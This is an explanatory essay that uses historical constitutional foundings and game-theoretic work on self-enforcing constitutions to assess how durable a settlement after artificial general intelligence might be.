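# Constitutional foundings as analogues for a settlement after artificial general intelligence

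## What is a constitutional founding, and why might AGI bring one about?

A constitutional founding is a short period in which people write the basic rules of a political order and put them into force, usually after the old order has broken down. Americans did this in 1787, the French in 1791 and again in 1793, and the West Germans, Japanese and South Africans in the twentieth century. The rules cover matters such as who may make laws, who commands the army, how rulers gain and lose office, and what no ruler may do to anyone.

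Some writers on the long-term future think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, may force another founding. They argue that AGI would upset so many of the conditions present institutions depend on that people would have to renegotiate society's basic rules. The result would be a post-AGI settlement, a set of basic rules for power, rights and resources that is agreed, or imposed by the strongest party, once AGI exists or is about to exist. These writers think such a settlement might last far longer than any constitution has so far. But AGI could reopen the rules without making the new ones any more durable than the old.

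### Why anyone expects a settlement

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to speed up research could drive a century of technological progress in just a few years, and that people would then face a rapid succession of decisions with large, hard-to-reverse consequences. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up the making of better AI, so that technology advances far faster than before.

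The case for a founding rests on what AGI would change, since a legislature might handle speed alone by passing more laws. Rulers today depend on soldiers who can refuse to fire, officials who can stall and workers who can strike. If machines can do all of these jobs, that dependence weakens, and with it a check on power that constitutions mostly take for granted. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, therefore puts the survival of democracy under an automated army and police high on its list of problems for the period. Other items on the list concern property. Deuterium in seawater (a fuel for fusion), the surface of the oceans and solar energy in space could all become very valuable, and little existing law governs who may take them. Somebody would also have to decide what rights digital minds hold if some AI systems can suffer or have interests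 of their own, and one person, one vote would be hard to apply to beings that can copy themselves.

One country or company might also get far ahead of the rest. Forethought's researchers have sketched an international convention on these questions, and they want it to meet before any one country has far greater power than all others, while rivals can still make credible threats. People who build AI have worried about this for years. *The Enlightened Absolutists*, an essay by the political economist Andy Hall, opens with a 2017 email in which Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI warned Elon Musk against a structure "where you could become a dictator if you chose to".

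MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) suggests why the new rules might last. Civilisation has changed constantly so far, but he thinks the causes of that change could end. Rulers die, and they cannot fix their successors' values or build institutions that will reliably carry out their wishes after their death. Advanced AI might remove all of these limits. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) goes further, arguing that AGI would make it technically feasible to build institutions that pursue a chosen set of values for millions of years. "Lock-in" usually means an event after which a much smaller range of long-run outcomes remains likely.

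MacAskill thinks such events are likely enough to plan for, though he does not claim to be confident that they will happen. Forethought's researchers concede that if the change comes slowly enough, ordinary politics could handle it without a convention. In that case, the better comparison might be the century or so over which industrial countries built up labour law and the welfare state statute by statute.

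### What counts as a constitution

The word "constitution" has a narrow sense and a broad one, and much confusion about foundings comes from switching between them. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, call the narrow sense the "big C" Constitution, a formal text that a country adopts as its highest law. Their census includes any document that has a name such as "Constitution" or "Basic Law", contains provisions that make it the highest law, or changes the basic pattern of authority by setting up or suspending an executive or a legislature.

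The "little c" constitution is everything else that settles how a country is governed, including court rulings, electoral laws and habits that politicians treat as binding. Britain runs largely on these. Even the United States relies on them heavily. Its Supreme Court reviews laws against the constitution, although no clause explicitly gives it that job. Elkins and colleagues found that only a third of the constitutions then in force had a provision on how the country selects its legislators, one of the first things most people would expect a constitution to settle. So a founding text may leave a great deal open, and part of what people later credit to the founders is the work of later judges and politicians.

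Entrenchment usually sets a written constitution above other law. An entrenched rule is harder to change than ordinary law. A legislature that can pass a tax by simple majority might need two-thirds of its members, or a referendum, to alter an entrenched clause. Some constitutions also make certain clauses unamendable.

A constitution can be changed by amendment, which follows its own procedure for change, or by replacement, which does not. By this test, as Elkins and colleagues note, the American constitution of 1787 was a replacement. The delegates had met to revise the states' earlier charter, the Articles of Confederation, but they ignored both their instructions and the Articles' amendment procedure.

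The distinction between amending and replacing a constitution is procedural, but it usually reflects how much the constitution changes. Elkins and colleagues compared texts on 92 features. They found a correlation of 0.98 between a constitution before and after a year of amendments, where 1 would be a perfect match, and 0.53 between a replacement and the text it displaced. But South Korea has repeatedly overhauled its whole constitution by formal amendment, and Afghanistan in 1990 made minor changes and called the result a new constitution.

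Ratification is the formal approval of a finished draft, usually by a body other than the one that wrote it. The approval may come from voters in a referendum, from state parliaments, or from specially elected conventions. Ratification lets people who had no part in the drafting reject the draft, which matters a good deal when the drafters' authority is in doubt.

### Who may write the first rules?

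That authority is nearly always in doubt. The French clergyman Emmanuel Joseph Sieyès gave the classic statement of the problem in January 1789. King Louis XVI had summoned the Estates-General, an assembly of clergy, nobility and commoners, and the three orders were quarrelling over how to vote. If each order cast a single vote, the clergy and nobility could always outvote the commoners, known as the Third Estate. The assembly could hardly settle this itself, because it had no agreed rule for voting. Sieyès called this a vicious circle in *What Is the Third Estate?*, the pamphlet that opens the English collection *Emmanuel Joseph Sieyès* (2014).

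Sieyès's answer was to separate two kinds of power. He argued that people who wish to live together form a nation before they have any government. At first they decide common matters among themselves. Once they are too many and too spread out for that, they entrust part of their power to representatives for limited purposes. The representatives cannot alter the terms of the trust, because those terms are the only source of their authority. The power to make a constitution must therefore lie outside the government, with the nation. Sieyès called this constituent power. Legislatures, ministers and courts have only constituted power, which a constitution grants them.

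Sieyès drew a strong conclusion from this: a nation cannot bind itself to its own constitution, even if it wants to. "What is a contract with oneself?" he asked. Where both parties are the same will, that will can release itself whenever it likes. He had a practical reason too. If a nation could speak only through fixed procedures, a tyrant who captured those procedures once could silence it for good. (Anyone who hopes to write permanent rules has to answer both arguments, and the second does not depend on any theory of what a nation is.)

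He proposed that France choose a body of "extraordinary representatives" through its 40,000 parishes, with one task and a limited term. Existing rules would not bind them. He cared little how they were elected or how they debated, as long as they acted on a mandate from the nation.

The people who write a political order's first rules have no prior rule that authorises them, because any such rule would itself be the first, and somebody would have had to write it. This is the founding paradox, and appealing to the nation does not resolve it. A nation of millions cannot act until someone has decided who belongs to it, who may call the election and how to count the votes. Sieyès himself decided who belonged, and he left out the privileged classes on the ground that they did no useful work (Bashkina, 2021, *Abbé Sieyès*).

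Readers have disagreed about what Sieyès meant. Some present-day democratic theorists take constituent power to be the people acting from below, against existing institutions. The French jurist Raymond Carré de Malberg read him as the theorist of representative government, as opposed to direct democracy. There is good evidence for the second reading, since Sieyès told the National Assembly that in a country like France the people could speak and act only through representatives. But if that reading is right, the paradox gets worse, because the only body that can confirm a claim to represent the nation at its founding is the one making the claim.

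American lawyers have their own version of the dispute. Mendenhall (2022), in *Was Washington's First Term Legitimate?*, describes two accounts of the convention of 1787. In what he calls the Formal Theory, the delegates acted under the power to amend the Articles of Confederation. In the Realist Theory, they discarded the Articles and acted of their own will. The Realist Theory is the standard view today, and the test of amendment and replacement also implies it.

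Foundings happen despite these problems. Founders borrow authority from the order they are replacing, or they act first and seek approval later, through ratification or years of obedience. Both methods require a population that broadly agrees on who is included. A settlement after AGI might have to cover several rival countries and perhaps digital minds, in which case who belongs would be one of the things in dispute.

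### "Constitutional moments"

Writers on AI often use the phrase "constitutional moment," which comes from *We the People*, a multi-volume history of American constitutional change by the Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman. Ackerman thinks American democracy runs on two tracks. Most of the time, citizens pay limited attention and leave decisions to politicians. On rare occasions, a movement persuades an extraordinary number of people to take part in a long argument about fundamentals, and if it wins, the result has the standing of higher law. The New Republic's reviewer lists the three occasions Ackerman identified: the adoption of the Constitution, the burst of constitutional change after the Civil War, and the New Deal of the 1930s.

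The New Deal is the controversial one because it greatly enlarged the federal government's powers without a formal amendment. *Civil Rights and Constitutional Moments*, published in Law & Liberty, objects that Ackerman's process lacks the certainty of the amendment procedure. People making higher law should at least know that they are making it, and a formal vote on a text makes that clear. The objection has force on the question of what courts should treat as law, but it does less to undermine the historical observation that Americans have remade their system of government more than once while keeping the text of 1787 in place.

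*AI as a Constitutional Moment*, a sequence of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, has since applied the phrase to AI. It defines such a moment as one in which people must renegotiate the fundamental structures that underpin society. It argues that AI brings one about because its effects could be both radical and rapid, and because it could take away the leverage that ordinary people have through their work. This usage is much looser than Ackerman's. It covers moral norms and ideas of a good life as well as law, and the renegotiation might take decades, produce no document, and go unrecognised by the people living through it. The sequence suggests that the first settled villages may have been an example.

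A founding is narrower than either. It has a text, identifiable drafters and a date, so researchers can check what happened afterwards. But if AGI changes society only in the diffuse way the forum sequence allows for, the record of written constitutions will be a weaker guide.

### Five foundings

The five national cases below involve six texts, because France wrote two constitutions in quick succession.

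| Founding | Who wrote the text | How it was adopted | How long it lasted | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1787 | A convention of delegates from twelve of the thirteen states | State conventions ratified it; nine were enough | Since 1789 (237 years) | Yes |
| France, 1791 | The National Constituent Assembly | The Assembly passed it and the king accepted it | Under a year, until the fall of the monarchy in August 1792 | No |
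| France, 1793 | The National Convention | The Convention passed it and voters approved it | It never took effect | No |
| West Germany, 1949 | A Parliamentary Council chosen by the state parliaments | The Western occupying powers approved it and ten of eleven state parliaments ratified it | Since 1949 (77 years) | Yes, for all of Germany since 1990 |
| Japan, 1947 | Staff of the American-led occupation, with revisions by Japanese officials and legislators | The Japanese parliament passed it as an amendment to the 1889 constitution | Since 1947 (79 years) | Yes |
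| South Africa, 1996 | A Constitutional Assembly made up of the parliament elected in 1994 | The Assembly passed it by more than two-thirds and the Constitutional Court certified it | Since February 1997 (29 years) | Yes |

Only some of these were revolutions in the ordinary sense. The French wrote both of their constitutions during one. The American delegates met four years after the peace treaty that ended their revolutionary war, when the states already had working governments. West Germany and Japan got their constitutions under foreign occupation after defeat in war. South Africa's came out of a negotiated transfer of power from a white minority government that still controlled the army and police when the talks began.

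The cases also differ in how much they relied on the old order's legal procedures. Japan's constitution moved the source of state authority from the emperor to the people, yet it went through the amendment procedure that an earlier emperor had laid down. South Africa's final text followed a procedure set out in an interim constitution, which the last apartheid parliament had enacted. Revolutionary France had much less existing legal procedure to draw on.

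The sample is biased toward constitutions that lasted. Four of the six texts are still in force, and three of those are more than seventy years old, whereas Elkins and colleagues estimate that more than half of all constitutions end before they are twenty years old. They counted 792 new constitutional systems between 1789 and 2006, of which 192 were still in force. Foundings tend to become famous because they lasted or because, as in France, they failed on a grand scale. The five cases can therefore show how a founding lasts or collapses, but they are a poor guide to how likely each outcome is.

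## How can one tell how much later history a founding fixed?

A constitution can last two centuries without having shaped much of what happened in them. To tell how much a founding fixed, one has to specify which later outcomes it is supposed to have fixed, then ask what would probably have happened without it.

### Four things a founding might fix

The text is the easiest thing to check, since anyone can compare the original wording with today's. For the institutions that the text sets up, namely parliaments, courts, provinces and offices, one has to check whether they do the jobs they were given. A founding may also fix the distribution of power and wealth, for instance by protecting existing landowners or giving one region extra seats in the legislature. And it may fix people's values, meaning what they think is right and what they want their government to do.

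These four things can change separately. Britain has kept a monarch, a House of Lords and a House of Commons for centuries, while nearly all power over legislation has passed to the Commons. A revolution can abolish every institution in a country and leave the same families owning the land. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) argued that any claim about a historical turning point must therefore name the institution that changed. A crisis may remake a country's parties without changing its type of regime. The claim that a founding fixed a country's future is too vague to test, but one can test whether it fixed which regions control the upper house.

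Writers on the long-term future care most about values. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill says that the persistence of values matters much more than the survival of any particular ruler or regime. But values are the hardest of the four to observe, and drafters have the least direct control over them.

### Why a surviving text proves little

One problem is that governments may ignore the text. James Madison, a leading delegate at the American convention of 1787, called written rights "parchment barriers". Chilton and Versteeg, in *Our Theory on How Rights Matter in a Nutshell*, summarise their large study of whether he was right. According to *Empirical Constitutional Studies*, Dyevre's (2023) review of the resulting book, the two law professors collected data on rights in the constitutions of 194 countries from 1946 to 2016 and examined eight rights in detail. For each one, they compared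 violations before and after countries adopted it, using as a control group countries that had made no such change over an eleven-year window. They also surveyed 200 constitutional experts in 100 countries and carried out case studies in five.

Three of the eight rights were associated with better behaviour by governments: the right to unionise, the right to form political parties and freedom of religion. Free speech, freedom of movement, the ban on torture, and the rights to education and healthcare were not.

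Chilton and Versteeg attribute the difference to who can defend each right. To punish a government for breaking the constitution, citizens have to agree that it has done so, and each needs some assurance that others will join in. Unions, parties and churches can provide both, and they have a strong motive to do so because they cannot operate without the right in question. Free speech has no such built-in defender. In their survey experiment in Turkey, telling respondents that a ban on Wikipedia violated the constitution's free speech clause barely changed support for the ban. Telling Americans that torturing terrorist suspects violated the Bill of Rights also barely changed their support for torture.

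The two authors call even the rights that work "speed bumps", because they slow a repressive government but don't always stop it. The evidence is observational, since researchers can't assign constitutions at random, and Dyevre advises against treating the results as settled until other researchers replicate them. If the results hold up, the organised groups a founding leaves in place are a better guide to its later effects than its promises to individuals.

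Gutmann, Metelska-Szaniawska and Voigt (2025), in *Can new constitutions tighten the reins?*, studied how constitutional changes in 171 countries between 1951 and 2020 affected governments' compliance with their constitutions. In democracies, new constitutions led to lasting improvements in compliance. Elsewhere the effect was small and soon faded. In an earlier draft, with data going back to 1900, the effect of a new constitution was hard to separate from that of the politics around it. Becoming a democracy raised compliance about three times as much as adopting a new constitution did. In countries that were already democratic, compliance had been improving before the constitution changed, and they detected no added effect from the new text. Amendments made no lasting difference anywhere.

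A text can also stay the same while its meaning changes. In 1896 the US Supreme Court held that a clause promising "equal protection of the laws" allowed racially segregated railway cars. In 1954 it held that the same clause, whose wording had not changed, forbade segregated public schools. Someone who compared only the texts would miss this change.

Finally, the same outcome might have come about without the founding. Capoccia and Kelemen illustrate this with the European Union, whose treaties gradually became something close to a constitution. In 1963 and 1964 the European Court of Justice ruled that individuals could rely on European law in national courts and that it overrode conflicting national law. Lawyers treat these rulings as the foundations of the system. But the court had a lasting interest in enlarging its authority and a steady flow of cases in which to do it, so it might well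 have reached the same doctrines a few years later.

The two authors give more weight to Article 177 of the Treaty of Rome, which took effect in 1958. It let national judges refer questions of European law to the court, and these referrals produced the steady flow of cases. A low-level German customs official had suggested the article, and it could easily have been left out. The governments that signed the treaty did not foresee the article's effects.

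### Measuring what a founding fixed

*AGI and Lock-in* treats a feature of the long-run future as locked in once uncertainty about how it will turn out has fallen greatly. This is the uncertainty of an imagined observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations and is ignorant only of things that are unpredictable in practice, such as the weather. Similarly, *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* gives a historical event an 80% chance if it happens in 80% of the possible versions of the case.

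The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier defined lock-in as a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. It is hard to say for whom change must be impossible. A legislature may be free to repeal a rule but never want to. MacAskill regards such cases, in which the people in power could change things but won't, as central to lock-in. They are common in constitutional history too, so the number of votes needed to amend a rule is a poor guide to how firmly it is fixed.

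The following example is purely illustrative. Suppose that, before a founding, the observer thinks a country is equally likely to be federal or centralised a century later. That is one bit of uncertainty, the same as for the toss of a fair coin. After the founding, the observer puts the chance of a federal state at 90%. The standard formula for uncertainty gives

−(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits.

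The founding has removed a little over half of the uncertainty. Nearly half remains, even at odds of nine to one.

A fall in uncertainty is not the same as influence, however. If a founding turned a 90% chance of a centralised state into a 90% chance of a federal one, the uncertainty would be 0.47 bits both before and after, though the founding had reversed the country's prospects. The idea of a critical juncture deals with this better. Capoccia and Kelemen define one as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect a given outcome. They judge how critical it was by two things. The "probability jump" is the rise in the outcome's probability, with extra credit if the outcome ends up close to certain. The "temporal leverage" is the length of the legacy relative to the length of the juncture. They suggest combining the two as

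criticalness = (P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁) × ln(T₁ / T₀).

Here P₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₁ is its probability afterwards. T₀ is how long the juncture lasted, and T₁ is the time from its end to the outcome. The logarithm keeps very old events from scoring highest on age alone. A legacy 1,000 times as long as its juncture scores only 1.5 times as much as one 100 times as long as its juncture.

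The paper offers the formula to clarify disagreements over which event mattered more, not as a way for historians to calculate scores. It notes that a decision made years in advance that raises an outcome's probability from 0.1 to 0.6 can be more critical than one made a few hours before that raises it from 0.9 to 0.95. The first part of the formula gives about 0.33 for the early decision and 0.05 for the late one. But the early decision also increases the uncertainty from 0.47 bits to 0.97, because the outcome was unlikely before and is now close to a toss-up. A founding can therefore have a large influence on later history without locking anything in.

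MacAskill's essay makes a related distinction between persistence and contingency. An effect is persistent if it lasts, and contingent, or "path-dependent" in his terms, if it could easily not have happened. Only effects that are both can be credited to a founding. The European court's doctrines have persisted, but they may not have depended much on what the judges did in 1963.

Persistence has been rare for many reasons. Besides the deaths of rulers, *AGI and Lock-in* lists foreign intervention, new technologies that favour new values, and rebellion from within. How much each has mattered is uncertain. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

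### Did the founding matter, or did the country?

The main objection to all this is that foundings have little effect of their own. On this view, a country's long-standing habits, administration and social structure determine how it develops, and the founders merely write down, or fail to prevent, what would have happened anyway.

In *L'ancien régime et la révolution* (1856), Tocqueville made the classic case that the monarchy had built France's centralised administration, which people commonly credited to the Revolution or Napoleon. Well before 1789, a royal council and its ministers were governing the provinces through appointed officials called intendants, who supervised taxes, roads and the affairs of towns. The Revolution completed this long-running project of the old order by abolishing the nobles' privileges and the old provinces, which had stood in the way of central control. Napoleon's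 prefects then did much the same work as the intendants.

Recent statistical work gives the objection some support. Gutmann, Lewczuk-Czerwińska and colleagues (2025), in *Culture and constitutional compliance*, conclude that constitutional commitments are more credible in countries with individualistic cultures, and that the effects of formal rules depend on the surrounding informal rules. Other researchers have linked present-day constitutional compliance to a country's history of representative assemblies.

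But Tocqueville's argument about administration concerns only one of the four things a founding might fix. Even if the intendants and the prefects were much alike, the end of noble privilege could still have changed who held power and wealth. The work on culture is also compatible with foundings mattering, because founders may choose which promises a government makes even if culture determines whether it keeps them.

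Three kinds of evidence could help separate the two views. One is near misses, where the people in charge considered another option and only narrowly rejected it. If deep continuity is right, the rejected option should have led to a similar outcome. Capoccia and Kelemen use as a model the historian Henry Ashby Turner's account of Germany in January 1933, the month Hitler became chancellor. Turner concluded that full democracy could no longer be restored but a military regime was still possible, and that about a dozen men were free to choose between that and Hitler. Their decision led to twelve years of Nazi rule. Near misses are much weaker evidence about a whole century, because the longer the gap, the less plausible it is that everything else would have stayed the same.

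Another test is to compare similar countries that made different choices, since an option one country rejected may have been tried in another. Capoccia compared European democracies that collapsed between the world wars with others that survived similar crises, and found that leaders' decisions played an important part in survival. A historian who studied only the collapses could not tell which decisions made the difference. The method is limited because countries that look alike may differ in ways nobody has measured, and because later founders learn from earlier ones, so the cases are not independent.

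Reforms imposed from outside are probably the best evidence. When a country writes its own rules, the same culture may produce both the rules and the later behaviour, so a match between them is weak evidence that the rules caused the behaviour. A conqueror's rules avoid this problem, at least if the conqueror did not choose where to go because of local conditions. For example, Paris adopted an official keep-right rule for traffic in 1794, and, as Capoccia and Kelemen recount, Napoleon's conquests spread it to Belgium, the Netherlands, Germany, Poland and beyond. Those countries still drive on the right. But this rule is unusually easy to preserve, because almost nobody gains by breaking it. Economists have applied the same reasoning to the more important legal reforms that French armies brought to parts of Germany.

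Of the five national foundings, Japan's and West Germany's come closest to this kind of test. But occupiers also bring soldiers and money and remove the previous rulers, so even there it is hard to say how much the constitution itself shaped what followed.

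## What makes a constitution last when nobody stands above it to enforce it?

An occupying army can enforce a constitution while it stays, but most constitutions have never had such an enforcer. If a company breaks a contract, a court can order it to pay and send officials to seize its assets if it refuses. Nobody can do the same to a president who cancels an election. Constitutional judges, whom Elkins and colleagues describe as "long on right but short on might", may rule against him, but he commands the army.

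For this reason, Russell Hardin (1989) and Peter Ordeshook (1992) argued that a constitution is not a contract. It lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that each party strong enough to break it expects to do worse by breaking it. That expectation depends largely on what each party thinks the others will do. A general who thinks the other generals would refuse to join a coup has good reason not to attempt one, and the other generals have the same reason if they think he would refuse to join theirs.

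### A ruler and two groups of citizens

The best-known model of this problem is in the political scientist Barry Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997). It treats the protection of rights as a coordination problem among citizens, who could stop a ruler by acting together but often have different interests. The payoffs below come from a laboratory experiment based on his model, reported in the economists Cason and Mui's *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (2012).

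The ruler moves first and can exploit group A, group B, both, or neither. The groups then decide at the same time whether to submit or resist. Exploitation fails only if both resist, and a group that resists loses 1 point whether or not the resistance works. An exploited group loses 6 points, of which 3 go to the ruler and 3 are wasted. A ruler who exploits only one group gives 1 of those 3 points to the other group in return for its support.

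| Ruler's choice | Both submit | Only A resists | Only B resists | Both resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect both groups | 6, 8, 8 | 6, 7, 8 | 6, 8, 7 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Exploit both groups | 12, 2, 2 | 12, 1, 2 | 12, 2, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Exploit only A | 8, 2, 9 | 8, 1, 9 | 8, 2, 8 | 0, 7, 7 |

Each cell lists the points for the ruler, A, and B, in that order. Exploiting only B gives the same results as exploiting only A, with A and B swapped.

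Suppose the ruler exploits both groups. Each group gets 2 points if it submits, 7 if both resist, and 1 if it resists alone. So each wants to resist if the other will. A group does better on average by resisting if it thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that the other will join in.

A clear written limit can provide that confidence. If the constitution requires an election every four years and the fourth year passes without one, both groups can see the breach, and each knows the other can see it too. Game theorists call such a rule a focal point, because it gives people who cannot easily consult each other a common signal to act on.

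But clarity does not help if the ruler exploits only A. Even if B sees that the ruler has broken the constitution, it gets 9 points by submitting and only 7 or 8 by resisting. A can work this out, so it also submits and gets 2 points instead of 1. The ruler gets 8 points, 2 more than for respecting both groups, while the total for all three falls from 22 to 19. If the game is played only once by people who care only about their own points, respecting both groups is never a stable outcome.

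Weingast's answer was that the parties meet again. Suppose each group resists any exploitation, even of the other group, for as long as the other has always done so too. If either group ever submits, both give up resisting for good and the ruler exploits them both from then on. Now B has to weigh 9 points today and 2 in every later round against 7 today and 8 in every later round. Let *d* be how much B values a point in the next round relative to a point now. B should resist if

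7 + 8*d*/(1 − *d*) > 9 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*),

which is true whenever *d* is greater than 1/4. B gives up 2 points today to protect 6 points in each later round, so it needs only modest patience. The ruler, expecting both groups to resist, leaves them alone.

The written limit matters more when the rounds repeat than it does in a single round. B has to treat an attack on A as an attack on the rules that protect B, which it can do only if both groups count the same acts as attacks. If B sincerely thinks the seizure of A's land was lawful, B will not resist, and A will see this as a betrayal.

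But the repeated game has other stable outcomes, including one in which the ruler exploits A forever and B goes along with it. So the model explains how a constitution could enforce itself, but doesn't establish that any particular one will.

Cason and Mui also noticed that rulers can use repetition to their advantage, by rewarding B for staying quiet and making B the next victim if it defends A. In their experiment, 378 people played repeated versions of the game for money, and the economists compared the results with an earlier experiment in which players met new partners every round. Without messages, rulers there exploited somebody in 92.5% of rounds once players had some experience. Playing with the same partners for an unpredictable number of rounds reduced this only to 87.9%. When the two groups could also send each other private, non-binding messages about whether they meant to resist,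 it fell to 53.2%.

The favoured group's message about whether it would resist mattered most. In the games of unpredictable length, both groups resisted in 65% of cases where both had said they would, but in under 3% of cases where only the victim had said so. In nine of the eight-round games where exploitation persisted, only the favoured group resisted the ruler's first attempt. In eight of those nine, the ruler then targeted that group, as the economists had feared. Favoured groups resisted more often when the experimenters hid from the ruler which group was which.

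*Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game* (Cason and Mui, 2007) tested an earlier version without repetition and found that messages raised the share of rounds without exploitation from 7% to between 25% and 37%. But rulers who could read the messages used them to pick their targets. These results are good evidence that coordination is an obstacle even when everyone knows the payoffs. They are weaker evidence about written constitutions, because the players were students who exchanged private signals, played for small sums, and had no public text to coordinate around.

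The people who actually enforce a constitution may also be few. Elkins and colleagues think they are more often elites than ordinary citizens. Dragu and Polborn (2021), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, look at the officials who carry out a ruler's orders. An official has reason to refuse an illegal order if the ruler may lose power and a later government may punish those who obeyed. Officials also watch one another, since refusing is much safer if colleagues refuse too. A law that specifies which orders are illegal can therefore serve as a focal point inside the government.

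### Raising the value of losing

*Self-Enforcing Constitutions* (Mittal and Weingast, 2013) sets out a general theory of why some constitutions survive. *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution* (Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast, 2015) argues that a constitution needs focal points and must also lower the stakes of politics, both for ordinary citizens and for powerful elites. *The Stability of Constitutions*, in Law & Liberty, explains that lower stakes matter because people who fear for their property or safety under a government will often support unconstitutional action against it.

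To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a party has just lost an election and can either accept the result or fight. If it wins the fight, it takes everything, worth 100 points, and if it loses, it gets nothing. Either way, it loses 30 points by fighting. At even odds, fighting is therefore worth 50 − 30 = 20. If accepting defeat would leave the party with nothing, it will fight. But if the constitution protects its members' property, its control of some provinces and its chance to win next time, and these are together worth 40, it does better by accepting the result.

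Protections stop working when the losing party is too likely to win a fight. In the same example, an 80% chance of winning makes fighting worth 50, so a guaranteed 40 will not keep that party peaceful. *Constitution or Conflict?* (Grossman, 2002) accordingly lists as one condition for a self-enforcing constitution that no party to the dispute has a big advantage in civil conflict. Founders have much less control over who would win a war than over the protections they draft for losers.

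Protections are usually rules that a majority cannot override, such as supermajority requirements or guaranteed seats. Critics call these rules anti-democratic, a complaint that Rodriguez and Weingast (2025) address in *Constitutional Stability and the Role of Countermajoritarian Rules*. The complaint is fair, because a veto strong enough to reassure a nervous minority will also let that minority block things most voters want.

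A bargain that suits everyone at the founding may not suit them thirty years later, and Ordeshook pointed out that a constitution can stop being self-enforcing if its benefits shift between groups. So a constitution also has to be able to adapt. *The Constitutional Choices of 1787 and Their Consequences* (Mittal, Rakove and Weingast, 2010) illustrates this with the American Articles of Confederation, which could be amended only if every state agreed. A proposed 5% duty on imports, meant to help Congress borrow, failed because Rhode Island refused.

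Elkins and colleagues connect adaptation to presidents' ambitions. A president constrained by the constitution can obey it, amend it by its own procedure, persuade a court to reinterpret it, or get rid of it. Term limits in Latin America have led to most of these. Getúlio Vargas, barred from re-election, declared Brazil's 1934 constitution void in 1937 and replaced it. Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela faced opponents in the legislature who blocked amendments, and they also oversaw replacements that extended the presidential term. In the 1990s and 2000s, presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia got extra terms by amendment, and the constitutions survived. Mexico has kept its one-term limit since 1917.

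These cases cast doubt on survival as a sign that a constitution works. The Brazilian, Argentine and Colombian constitutions lasted partly because their rules for presidents were loosened. Only Mexico held its presidents to the original rule, and a single party ran the country for most of that time.

### How long constitutions last

Lasting constitutions are uncommon, which the theory helps explain. Elkins and colleagues report a mean life of 17 years for the constitutions in their 2007 census. They estimate that half end by age 18 and about 19% are still in force at age 50, although elsewhere in the paper they put the second figure at 25%. About 7% end before age two. The Dominican Republic has had 29 constitutions since 1844, almost always under authoritarian governments.

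An average of this kind must account for constitutions still in force. Leaving them out, or treating them as if they all ended in 2006, would make constitutions look shorter-lived than they are. Survival analysis, which medical researchers also use, counts each one as having lasted at least until 2006.

The method also yields a hazard rate, the chance that a constitution ends in a given year if it has survived up to then. If 100 constitutions reach age ten and 4 end within the year, the hazard at age ten is 4%. A constant 4% hazard would end half of all constitutions within 17 years and leave about one in eight at age 50. In fact, somewhat more survive, which fits the finding that the risk declines with age overall.

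A constitution's risk of ending declines with age, but not steadily. It peaks at around age ten and again at around 35, and stays fairly high until almost fifty. Too few constitutions have lasted longer for a reliable estimate, but even very old ones can end, as Sweden's did when it was replaced in 1974 after 165 years. The decline has two possible explanations. People may grow attached to an old constitution and learn to defend it, as Elkins and colleagues suggest. Or weak constitutions may end first, in which case no individual constitution becomes safer as it ages.

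The average lifespan of a constitution varies widely by region and period. It is 32 years in Western Europe, 19 in Asia, 12.4 in Latin America and 10.2 in Africa. Constitutions lasted 21 years on average up to the First World War and 12 years since, and the trend towards shorter lives remains after controlling for wars, coups, wealth and the design of the text. So either founders have not become any better at making constitutions last, or conditions have become harder in ways the data do not capture.

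Later estimates are similar. The lifespan usually quoted from the 2009 book *The Endurance of National Constitutions* is 19 years, and Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012), in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions*, estimate that half of the democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 would fail within 16 years. Democracy alone evidently does not make a constitution last much longer.

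Crises explain part of the risk that a constitution will be replaced. In the 2007 study, a coup roughly doubled that risk, and defeat in war raised it by about half. New constitutions in neighbouring countries also raised it, perhaps because politicians copy one another. But more than half of constitutions survived major shocks of this kind, and only about half of all replacements came within three years of a change of regime. Much of the risk must therefore depend on the constitution or the country.

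### Does it help to make a constitution easy to amend?

Elkins and colleagues estimated that a constitution that is easy to amend has a 70% chance of reaching age 50, against 13% for one that is hard to amend. "Easy" and "hard" here mean one standard deviation above and below the average ease of amendment, so neither is an extreme case. Constitutions that let a court review laws also had about a 43% lower risk of ending at any given time, which fits the idea that judges can update a text by reinterpreting it.

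These figures depend on a measure of how easy each constitution is to amend. The study estimated which procedures go with frequent amendment, looking at such things as the size of the majority required and the number of bodies that must agree. It then scored each constitution on its procedures alone, holding everything else about the country at the average. It did not simply count amendments, because the troubles that lead a country to amend its constitution may also lead it to replace it.

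This removes only part of the problem, because countries choose their procedures. Groups that trust each other may accept an easy amendment rule, and their constitution would probably have lasted anyway, while those that fear each other may insist on high barriers and see their constitution collapse because of the fear. Comparing the two would make flexibility look more protective than it is.

Ginsburg and Melton, who co-wrote the earlier work, argued in a 2015 article that a country's amendment culture matters more than its formal rules. By amendment culture they meant shared attitudes about whether changing the constitution is normal or desirable. Their rough measure of it was the rate at which a country had amended its previous constitution. This rate was a better predictor than the amendment procedure of how often the country amended its current constitution. If they are right, a country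 cannot make itself more willing to amend its constitution by copying a flexible amendment clause. The 70% and 13% would then describe two kinds of country, and drafters should not expect a gain of that size from rewriting one article.

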